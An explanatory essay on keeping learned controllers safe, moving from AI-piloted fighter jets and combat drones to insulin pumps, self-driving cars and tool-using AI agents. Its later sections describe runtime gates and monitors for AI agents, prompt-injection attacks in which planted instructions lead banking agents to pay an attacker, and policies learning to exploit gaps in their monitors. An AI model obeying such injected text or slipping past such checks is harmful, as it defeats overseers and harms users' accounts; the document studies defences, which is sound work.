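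The protection provided by the airspace also changed. Defence Industry Europe's *Saab and Helsing achieve breakthrough in AI integration* reports that the design allowed flights "without restriction to experimental test aircraft or limited test ranges". That claim expresses strong confidence in the separation and in the pilot.

Preventing a crash was also easier for the pilot than in an ACE dogfight. Two jets 40 nautical miles apart and closing at 1,640 feet per second take almost two and a half minutes to meet, so the pilot has plenty of time to step in if the aircraft is heading for a collision or the sea. Judging the tactics is harder. If Centaur turns away ten seconds too late to escape a missile, the pilot may see nothing wrong until the missile has been launched.

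Helsing can also change the agent quickly. TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* reports that Centaur gathered the equivalent of 50 years of a pilot's flying in a few hours of simulation. It quotes Antoine Bordes of Helsing calling the ability to update the model "one of the key successes". As with ACE, each flight is weaker evidence about the next version when the agent is easier to change.

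### Drones with replaceable pilots

The US Air Force has taken the separation furthest in its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. General Atomics builds the YFQ-42A and Anduril the YFQ-44A. Both went into production in 2026, and the Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* gives a target of more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade.

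Each drone has two layers of software. *Flight autonomy* comes from the aircraft's maker. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA’s AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*, Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the programme, describes it as "the basic things that make sure that the aircraft flies and it's safe". *Mission autonomy* is the AI pilot, which turns a person's general directions into commands for the flight autonomy. The government owns the standard for the connection between them, so any compliant AI pilot should work with any compliant aircraft.

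In February 2026, Collins Aerospace's Sidekick software flew the YFQ-42A and Shield AI's Hivemind flew the YFQ-44A. During the Hivemind flight, the YFQ-44A switched to Anduril's own software, Lattice. According to the magazine, the companies needn't worry about the aircraft's safety when they change an AI pilot, because the underlying flight software stays the same.

That would be true if the lower layer handled every danger, but it may not be responsible for avoiding other aircraft. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, whose unit is working out how to use the drones, compared the AI pilots to student pilots, who must first show that they can fly, keep to their own airspace and avoid other aircraft. If avoiding other aircraft is the AI pilot's job, then an update to it can affect whether the drone hits a teammate. Engineers could put a separate collision monitor in the flight autonomy, but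 the public descriptions don't make clear which layer has that job. The answer will soon matter, because the drone has already flown with crewed fighters and Anduril is working towards a real demonstration of teamwork, as *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s* (Newdick, 2026) reported in September.

The size of the fleet also helps with the shortage of flying hours. If 150 drones each flew 200 hours a year, they would log 30,000 hours, which no test jet could do. A year without an accident would then show at 95% confidence that accidents happen less than once in 10,000 hours. But the result would apply to only one combination of aircraft and software, left unchanged for the year. The Air Force has funded three companies to compete in six-month phases, which with two aircraft makes six combinations, and it wants constant updates.

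It will also pay the full licence fee only if operators' feedback and combat performance justify it. This is a sensible way to buy useful software but a poor way to find failures that happen once in 10,000 hours, because most operators will never see one.

### The crash of a YFQ-42A

On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after taking off from an airfield in the California desert. The crash destroyed the aircraft but hurt nobody. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to "an autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". The company and the Air Force reviewed the accident together, changed the software and resumed flying by 21 May.

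The autopilot is part of the flight autonomy, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* distinguishes from the software that Shield AI and Collins are developing. So the official cause lies in the layer that is supposed to keep the aircraft safe whatever the AI pilot does.

It is easy to see how such an error could be fatal. A stable aircraft has its centre of gravity ahead of a certain point on its body, and the distance between the two is its stability margin. The further ahead it is, the more firmly the aircraft resists a change of pitch. For a given movement of the tail, the eventual change in the wing's angle to the air is proportional to

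1 / (stability margin).

General Atomics has not said how large the error was or in which direction, but as an illustration, if the autopilot assumes a margin of 5% of the wing's front-to-back width and the real figure is 2%, every correction has two and a half times the intended effect. The nose goes too far up, then too far down. An error in the weight also matters, because a heavier aircraft needs more speed to stay up. Just after takeoff, the aircraft also has almost no height in which to recover.

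The X-62A could fall back on F-16 controls that had been in service for decades. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* calls the YFQ-42A's system a "newly designed, high-performance autopilot" made for the prototype. A monitor can save an aircraft only if it has another controller to switch to, and neither General Atomics nor the Air Force has described one beneath the YFQ-42A's autopilot.

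In Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*, Helfrich said that the episode "validates our approach to accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk". He has a point, since a crash in the desert with no one on board costs money, and it is better to find such a fault there than in a war. He also said that the team had "pushed the envelope", which is a strange description of a weight and balance mistake just after takeoff. Ground checks and simulation ought to catch that kind of error, and a learned policy had no reported part in it.

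### When the link fails

A drone's operator can take over only while the data link works. *Lost-link behaviour* is what the aircraft does by itself when the link fails. The Navy's MQ-25A, an uncrewed tanker, illustrates the usual solution. Boeing's *How MQ-25A flies safely with no onboard pilot* (2026) explains that separate contingency software is designed to bring the aircraft back towards its starting point. Engineers tested this in the laboratory by cutting the link, satellite navigation and the engine.

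Returning home after losing the link is a reasonable rule for a tanker, but a combat drone in the middle of a formation must also avoid hitting another aircraft as it leaves. Jamming may cut the links of several drones at once and send them all along the same route. Each drone must also wait before deciding that its link is lost, and at 250 metres per second it travels 2.5 kilometres during a ten-second wait. The public accounts of the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A flights don't give the length of this wait or describe what the aircraft do next.

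They also do not describe *flight termination*, a last resort on many test ranges that deliberately brings an uncrewed aircraft down before it can reach people. It requires a large clear area. Ignoring air resistance, an aircraft flying level at 250 metres per second and 9,000 metres up would take about 43 seconds to fall and would travel nearly 11 kilometres in that time. Whoever triggers it must therefore do so well before the aircraft reaches the edge of the range. Over a battlefield or a crowded coast there may be no safe place for the aircraft to fall, so this protection may not be usable outside a test range.

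### Who decides to fire

The YFQ-44A fired its first missile in July 2026. *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026) gives Anduril's account of the sequence. The Lattice software received a target track, which is a record of an aircraft's position and direction. An operator then told the drone to engage, and it fired at a digital target rather than a physical one. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reported on 1 December that the YFQ-42A had made a similar shot from its internal weapons bay later in the year.

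The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons." The decision to fire belongs to a human operator, who keeps command "at all times". "At all times" can't be literally true of an aircraft that may lose its link, unless losing the link also prevents it from firing.

The same release quotes General Dale White as saying that the drone can carry out the steps of an attack by itself "within pilot-defined parameters". Those parameters determine how much the operator decides. An operator who picks out one aircraft on a screen has made the main decision, while one who marks an area and tells several drones to deal with whatever enters it has left most of the decision to the software. Even the first operator may know nothing about the target except what the track shows, as was the case for the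 Patriot crews who trusted their radar.

### What the rules require

The American rule on such weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which the department issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. The 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve every shot, though many people believe it does.

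The directive calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself once switched on. The department allows autonomous weapons, but senior officials must approve most of them before development and again before use. The Air Force's promise about its drones is therefore stricter than the directive, and the Air Force could relax it without breaking the directive if it got that approval. White's "parameters" could fall under either definition, depending on whether they identify specific targets or only describe them.

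The 2023 text also requires realistic testing against opponents who adapt, and retesting after a change to confirm that critical safety features still work. Retesting may prove the harder requirement to meet for software that its makers want to update constantly. Separating flight software from mission software helps most here, because earlier tests of the flight software can remain valid when only the mission software changes.

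Civil regulators are further behind, though they are aiming at a higher standard. In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them, leaving more independent systems for later. It proposed its first rules on trustworthy AI in aviation in November 2025. The industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE are writing a standard, ED-324/ARP6983, and planned to limit its first edition to networks that learn from examples with known right answers and stay fixed afterwards. Policies trained by reinforcement learning don't learn from such examples, so the first edition will probably not cover the kind of agent that flew the X-62A.

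## Whether the methods carry over to other high-stakes agents

Regulators have no settled way to certify a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The X-62A's engineers managed without one by making the aircraft safe whatever the policy did. The same approach might also work for an insulin pump, a car or a program with access to a bank account. Singletary and colleagues expect their Guardrails filter to work on at least ground vehicles and legged robots. They write that engineers who add the filter can test and deploy new algorithms "without additional safety risks".

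### The argument for transfer

People can safely use a policy they don't trust if a simpler system that they do trust keeps it within limits. This is the Simplex idea, and nothing in it is specific to aircraft, because the safety argument never mentions how the complex controller works. But it does rely on six premises:

1. People can write the harm as a limit on something measurable, such as height above the ground.
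2. The monitor can measure the relevant state without relying on the policy. Hobbs and colleagues wanted run-time assurance to be "completely independent" of the main controller, although in their design the two shared the aircraft's sensors.
3. From every state that the monitor permits, some trusted action leads to safety.
4. The monitor can detect the danger and act before the harm happens.
5. The policy does not learn to exploit gaps in the monitor, which can happen in any field if behaviour in those gaps earned more reward during training.
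6. The tests resemble the conditions of use.

For its own speed, load factor and altitude, the X-62A met most of these premises well. It met them less well for collisions with another jet, which is why so much depended on the people on board. Other agents have different weak points:

| | Insulin pump | Self-driving car | Software agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Blood glucose, its trend, recent food and the insulin still active | Position and speed of the car and everything near it | Permissions, balances, files and what the user has approved |
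| Limit | Glucose stays above 70 mg/dL | No collisions or traffic offences | No spending above a cap, no unapproved changes |
| Monitor | A fixed check on every dose | A separate collision check | A gate that checks each action before it runs |
| Fallback | Stop the insulin and alert the patient | Brake or pull over | Refuse the action and ask a person |
| Weakest premise | A safe fallback from every permitted state | An independent view of the state | A measurable limit |

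### Automated insulin dosing

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An automated system reads their glucose from a sensor under the skin and pumps in insulin to match. Too much insulin can lower glucose enough to make a person confused or unconscious, so doctors usually set the lower limit at 70 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL).

Working insulin-delivery systems let glucose fall below the 70 mg/dL limit every day. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, a review, describes a small randomised trial that compared a neural-network controller with an established algorithm. Patients' glucose was below the limit 1.9% of the time (27 minutes a day) with the network and 1.8% (26 minutes) with the algorithm. The danger depends on how low glucose goes and for how long, so the limit is more like Have Leash's soft limits than an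 altitude floor.

*Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) adds a fixed safety layer after the controller, which moves any dose outside the programmed bounds back inside them. This is easy to verify, but it doesn't directly limit how far glucose falls. For example, a bound of 0.3 units every five minutes still allows 3.6 units in an hour. If each unit eventually lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, a plausible figure for an adult, that hour's insulin would lower it by 180 mg/dL.

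A monitor that protects the patient's glucose also has to count the insulin already in the body, which keeps working for hours. A simple margin would be

h = G − S × I − 70,

where G is the present glucose, I is the number of units still active and S is how far each unit will lower glucose. At a glucose of 150 with two units active and S at 50, h is −20. The patient is well above the limit, but if the pump stops now, glucose will still fall to about 50 unless the patient eats. (The formula leaves out food still being digested and glucose released by the liver.) This patient is in the same position as two jets that are still 2,000 feet apart but can no longer turn away in time.

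This makes the fallback the weakest premise here. A pump can stop giving insulin but can't remove what it has already given. Eating sugar works, but the patient has to wake up and respond to the alarm. Stopping insulin for too long is also dangerous. The monitor can avoid the problem by keeping h positive, but S varies from person to person and rises with exercise. At a glucose of 150 with one unit active, h is 30 if S is 50, but −10 if S is 90.

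*A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* cites as an advantage of reinforcement learning that the policy needs no detailed model of the patient's physiology. But a monitor that predicts glucose needs such a model, so using one to bound the policy requires much of the modeling work that learning was supposed to avoid.

Speed is much less of a problem than in a dogfight, because glucose changes over minutes and a monitor could take a minute to decide with little loss.

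Tests of learned insulin controllers are a long way from normal use. Zhao, Chaw and colleagues (2025), in *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning*, say that safety and other problems have hindered the clinical use of such controllers. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* describes a learned controller that researchers tested on virtual patients who ate without telling the system. Zhang and colleagues warn that averages can hide low glucose even among virtual patients. If 19 patients spend 1% of their time below the glucose limit and one spends 20%, the average is 1.95%, close to the randomised trial's result.

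### Self-driving cars

Many traffic rules are easy to state as limits. In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) created a small programming language for such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and an action to enforce. They applied it to Apollo, Baidu's driving software, in eight scenarios where the car had broken a traffic law, crashed or failed to finish its journey. With rules written by people, the car complied in every run. Rules written by OpenAI's language model o1 worked in five of the eight scenarios. Because the scenarios were known failures, the results show that rules can correct a fault someone has already found, but not how often a car on the road would meet a new one.

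The human-written collision rule applies when the vehicle ahead is closer than 10 metres, and it changes the distances at which the car follows, yields and overtakes. The o1 rule makes the car stop suddenly for any obstacle within 5 metres. A car braking at 8 metres per second squared needs about 12 metres to stop from 50 kilometres an hour. If it starts braking 5 metres from a stationary obstacle, it can't stop in time at speeds above about 32 kilometres an hour. At walking pace, the o1 rule makes the car brake much harder than it needs to. The distance that triggers braking has to depend on speed, as the trip height does for a diving jet.

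A car has a better fallback than a jet or an insulin pump because it can stop, but where it stops matters. In one of the eight scenarios, the car had stopped in the fast lane because of an obstacle, and in another it was stuck behind a stationary vehicle. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) point out that a system that merely refuses to steer can cause a crash if the car is already heading for an obstacle at speed. They built a guardrail that replaces a dangerous action with a recovery action, and it did better in simulated driving and online shopping than systems that only block. They trained both the monitor and the recovery by reinforcement learning, which lets the guardrail handle situations for which nobody could write a rule but gives the "trusted" part the same verification problem as the policy.

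For a car, the premise most likely to fail is that the monitor has an independent view of the state. A jet can measure its own load factor with an accelerometer. A car's monitor has to find pedestrians and predict where they will walk, which is what the policy may be getting wrong. In the Uber crash in Tempe, a monitor that relied on the driving software's predictions of the pedestrian's path would have failed too. A simpler monitor could react to anything solid in the road, but it would also brake for objects that are harmless or about to move away, and sudden needless braking causes crashes.

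### Agents that run software or move money

A language model is a neural network trained on text. It becomes an agent when someone connects it to tools, which are programs that can read files, send emails or make payments. The model issues a *tool call* for each action, and a gate can check the call before it runs.

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, describe a gate of this kind from the company Corners. It turns an organisation's written policy into rules and applies them to every tool call. Take an airline's rule that nobody may modify a basic economy flight. In NOMOS, this becomes a record with five parts:

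- an identifier;
- a type, here "forbidden";
- the tools it covers, here the one that changes the flights in a reservation;
- a condition, here that the reservation is in basic economy;
- the original sentence from the policy.

When the agent tries to change a flight, the gate checks the cabin class. If it is basic economy, the gate blocks the call and returns the sentence from the policy, so the agent can try something else.

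The other type of rule is a "precondition", which blocks a call until a condition is true, such as the customer having confirmed a cancellation. When a fact is missing, a "forbidden" rule lets the call through, while a precondition blocks it. Preconditions are therefore preferred for confirmations and authorisations.

The gate takes its facts only from tool results and the user's own messages. If the agent writes that the user has agreed, that has no effect on the gate, because the agreement has to come from the user. This gives the gate much of the independence that a car's monitor lacks, at least when tools return clear records.

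A language model drafts the rules, and the drafts are often wrong. For example, a retail policy required authenticating each customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools used for authentication, so no customer could ever be authenticated. NOMOS has the model draft the rules five times, then uses ordinary code to compare each draft with the list of tools and fix or discard the ones that can't work. For the airline policy, 29 of 79 drafts had a defect of this kind. After the software also merged duplicates, ten rules were left. Checking a tool call doesn't involve a language model and takes about three microseconds.

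Yu and colleagues tested the gate on two public sets of simulated tasks. In τ²-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline and a shop. In AgentDojo, the agent does office and banking tasks, and an attacker has inserted instructions into documents or messages it reads. The agent ran on Gemma 4, a fairly small open model.

| Measure | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Airline: changes that broke a rule | 66.3% | 2.6% |
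| Airline: tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Shop: changes that broke a rule | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Shop: tasks completed | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Banking: attacks that succeeded | 46.5% | 0% |
| Banking: tasks completed, no attack | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Office messaging: attacks that succeeded | 70.5% | 0% |
| Office messaging: tasks completed, no attack | 90.5% | 14.3% |

The team measured violations with a separate set of hand-written rules, because the gate would have looked perfect by its own rules. The most impressive result was on the airline tasks, where the agent made 116 changes with the gate instead of 353 but completed at least as many tasks. In τ²-bench a forbidden change usually ruins the task, so refusing it gives the agent another chance. The improvement on single attempts could be luck, but the chance of completing a task twice in a row rose from 27.4% to 40.6%, which is hard to explain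 that way. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Yu et al., 2026) reports a similar effect from four small hand-written checks, which raised one model's success on the airline tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%.

NOMOS had produced no rule for two sentences of the policy, and violations of those sentences made up 21 of the 40 that remained in the shop. Running the system would not reveal such a gap. In the banking tests, the gate refused every payment to the attacker's account. But in 8 of 288 attacked tasks, the agent made an unwanted payment to somebody already in the user's payment history, which the rules allowed.

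The messaging result shows how much these safety rules can reduce the work an agent gets done. The rules let the agent act only on people, channels and links that the user has named. The gate therefore blocks much ordinary office work along with the attacks. For example, a request to summarise an article that a colleague posted breaks the rules because the link comes from something the agent reads. The agent completes 14.3% of its tasks, and it is safe mainly because it does very little. A jet would have the same problem if its safety trips were set so early that it never finished a fight.

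Yu and colleagues wrote the banking and messaging policies themselves, and designed parts of the messaging gate with the test tasks in mind. The airline and shop policies came with the benchmark, so the results on them are better evidence. The company has published the rules but not the program, so outsiders can't rerun the gate.

### A spending cap and a rule about honesty

How well the gate works depends on what it has to check. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) compares rules that a program can check exactly with rules that require a judgement about meaning.

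A daily spending cap is of the exact kind. Let c be the cap, s the amount already spent today and v the payment that the agent requests. The gate allows the payment only if

s + v ≤ c.

If an agent has a daily spending cap of $500 and has already spent $430, the gate that checks its payments allows one of $70 and refuses one of $71. The total starts each day at zero and no permitted payment can take it past the cap, so the cap holds for every possible agent. The proof requires a trustworthy clock, a gate that records each payment before checking the next, and no other way for the agent to spend, all of which are ordinary engineering. The cap limits the loss, but it doesn't ensure that the $70 goes to the right person or buys anything useful.

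Enforcing even some limits on money requires prediction. Pandya and colleagues give the example of a shopping agent that has to keep the user's bank balance above a month's living costs. If those costs are $2,000, the balance is $3,100 and a $900 bill is due tomorrow, a $300 purchase leaves $2,800 today but only $1,900 after the bill, so the gate has to stop the agent at $200. This prediction is still manageable because the amount of the bill is known.

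An agent can break the rule "do not mislead the customer" with a false statement or with a true one that leaves out a cheaper fare. Whether a message misleads depends on what the customer already believes and what a reasonable customer would want to know, and people disagree about both. No instrument measures how misleading a message is, and there is no agreed scale on which to set a limit.

Engineers can ask another language model to judge whether each message is misleading. Suppose the judge catches 95% of misleading messages and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones, and that 1% of 10,000 messages are misleading. It will catch 95 misleading messages, miss five, and flag 495 honest ones, so 84% of its alarms will be false. A stricter threshold reduces the misses but adds false alarms. Ray shows that the information available to the judge limits how good this trade-off can be under any rule. Blocking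 messages also changes what the agent writes next, so error rates measured before blocking begins may not hold afterward.

Those figures assume that somebody knows which messages are misleading. Yu and colleagues found disagreement over a much simpler rule, that the agent must get the customer's confirmation before making a change. Their hand-written checker and a language-model judge disagreed on 77 of 159 changes, in a sample chosen to include many violations. The records showed that the judge was wrong in 30 of those cases and the checker in three, and one case stayed unresolved. The other 43 depended on interpretation, such as whether one "yes" covers several changes or only the first. On the looser reading, the airline agent's violation rate without the gate was 36.8% instead of 66.3%.

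A company can replace part of the honesty rule with requirements a program can check, such as that the agent show the full price and the cancellation terms before taking payment. These checks are worthwhile, but a message can pass all of them and still mislead.

### Whether aviation is a special case

A sceptic could say these results were to be expected, because aviation is unusually easy to bound. Engineers can describe an aircraft's motion with a handful of variables and known equations, but nobody has equations for what a customer will do after reading an email. Even for aircraft, the Guardrails guarantee held only as far as its model was accurate.

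Aircraft also approach their limits gradually. A jet descending at 400 feet per second takes 12.5 seconds to drop from 10,000 feet to 5,000, and the monitor can measure its height throughout. A software agent can delete a company's database in one call. A control barrier function limits how fast a margin shrinks, so it can't help when the whole margin disappears in a single step.

Engineers can build into software much of the structure that physics provides in the air. Permissions work like a geofence. An agent without permission to delete files can't delete them, and engineers can show this without modeling the agent or its customers. Reversible actions, like altitude, leave time to recover. If the bank holds each payment for a day, or the system keeps deleted files for a month, a mistake becomes a gradual loss that somebody can still stop. Staged access resembles the build-up before a flight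 test. The agent might first only read data, then change a copy, then make small real payments, and get a higher cap only if each stage goes well.

Software can usually wait for a person's decision, which is an advantage over a jet that keeps moving. A payment does nothing until the gate releases it, so a person can take an hour to decide. But waiting can also do damage. If the gate stops an agent halfway through repairing a website it has taken offline, the site stays down.

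Some safeguards and human oversight already exist for other AI agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls by agents running on its models. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. These figures are rough because Anthropic used its own model to classify the calls, often without access to the customer's whole system.

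These figures are also less reassuring for long tasks. If 0.8% of calls are irreversible and they occur at random, an agent that makes 100 calls has a 55% chance of making at least one, and an agent that makes 500 has a 98% chance. Most of these calls will be harmless, such as an ordinary email to a customer, but somebody has to identify the harmful ones. Anthropic found human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones, so complex tasks get less checking even though they probably have more to check.

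Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, put the reply into mathematical form. They describe the agent's situation by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it can write to files and whether it has confirmation. Let V_k(s) be the highest possible chance of irreversible harm within k more calls, starting from situation s. Then

V_k(s) = max over permitted calls a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_{k−1}(s′),

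where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that call a leads to situation s′. V is 1 once the harm has happened and 0 once the agent has handed over to a person. Taking the maximum over all permitted calls covers every possible agent, just as the argument for a safety trip covers every possible policy. The designers remove permissions until V is low enough.

They estimate the probabilities from records of past use. If a call has never occurred in some situation, their method assumes the worst of its possible outcomes. The records in their main test contained no dangerous calls, so a simpler method certified zero risk, but an agent designed to cause harm then succeeded every time.

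Baheri and Wei tested one such filter on seven controllers (six language models and one scripted program) in a small simulated file system. Some runs included planted malicious instructions. Without the filter, the worst controller caused harm in 84.7% of its runs. With it, none of the 1,050 runs caused harm, which puts the average rate below 0.29% with 95% confidence. The filter had to forbid only about 4% of the combinations of situation and call. But the language models were small, and the researchers knew which facts mattered because they had designed the file system themselves.

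In a real company, nobody can be sure that the chosen facts capture everything relevant. If the omitted history can shift each call's outcome probabilities by one percentage point, the method has to add one point to the bound for every call. A ten-call task adds ten points, but a 100-call task adds 100, at which point the bound is uninformative.

The certificate remains valid when the company replaces the language model, which is an advantage for software that changes every few months. But changing the agent's tools or permissions invalidates it. With staged access, engineers therefore have to recompute the bound each time they expand the agent's permissions.
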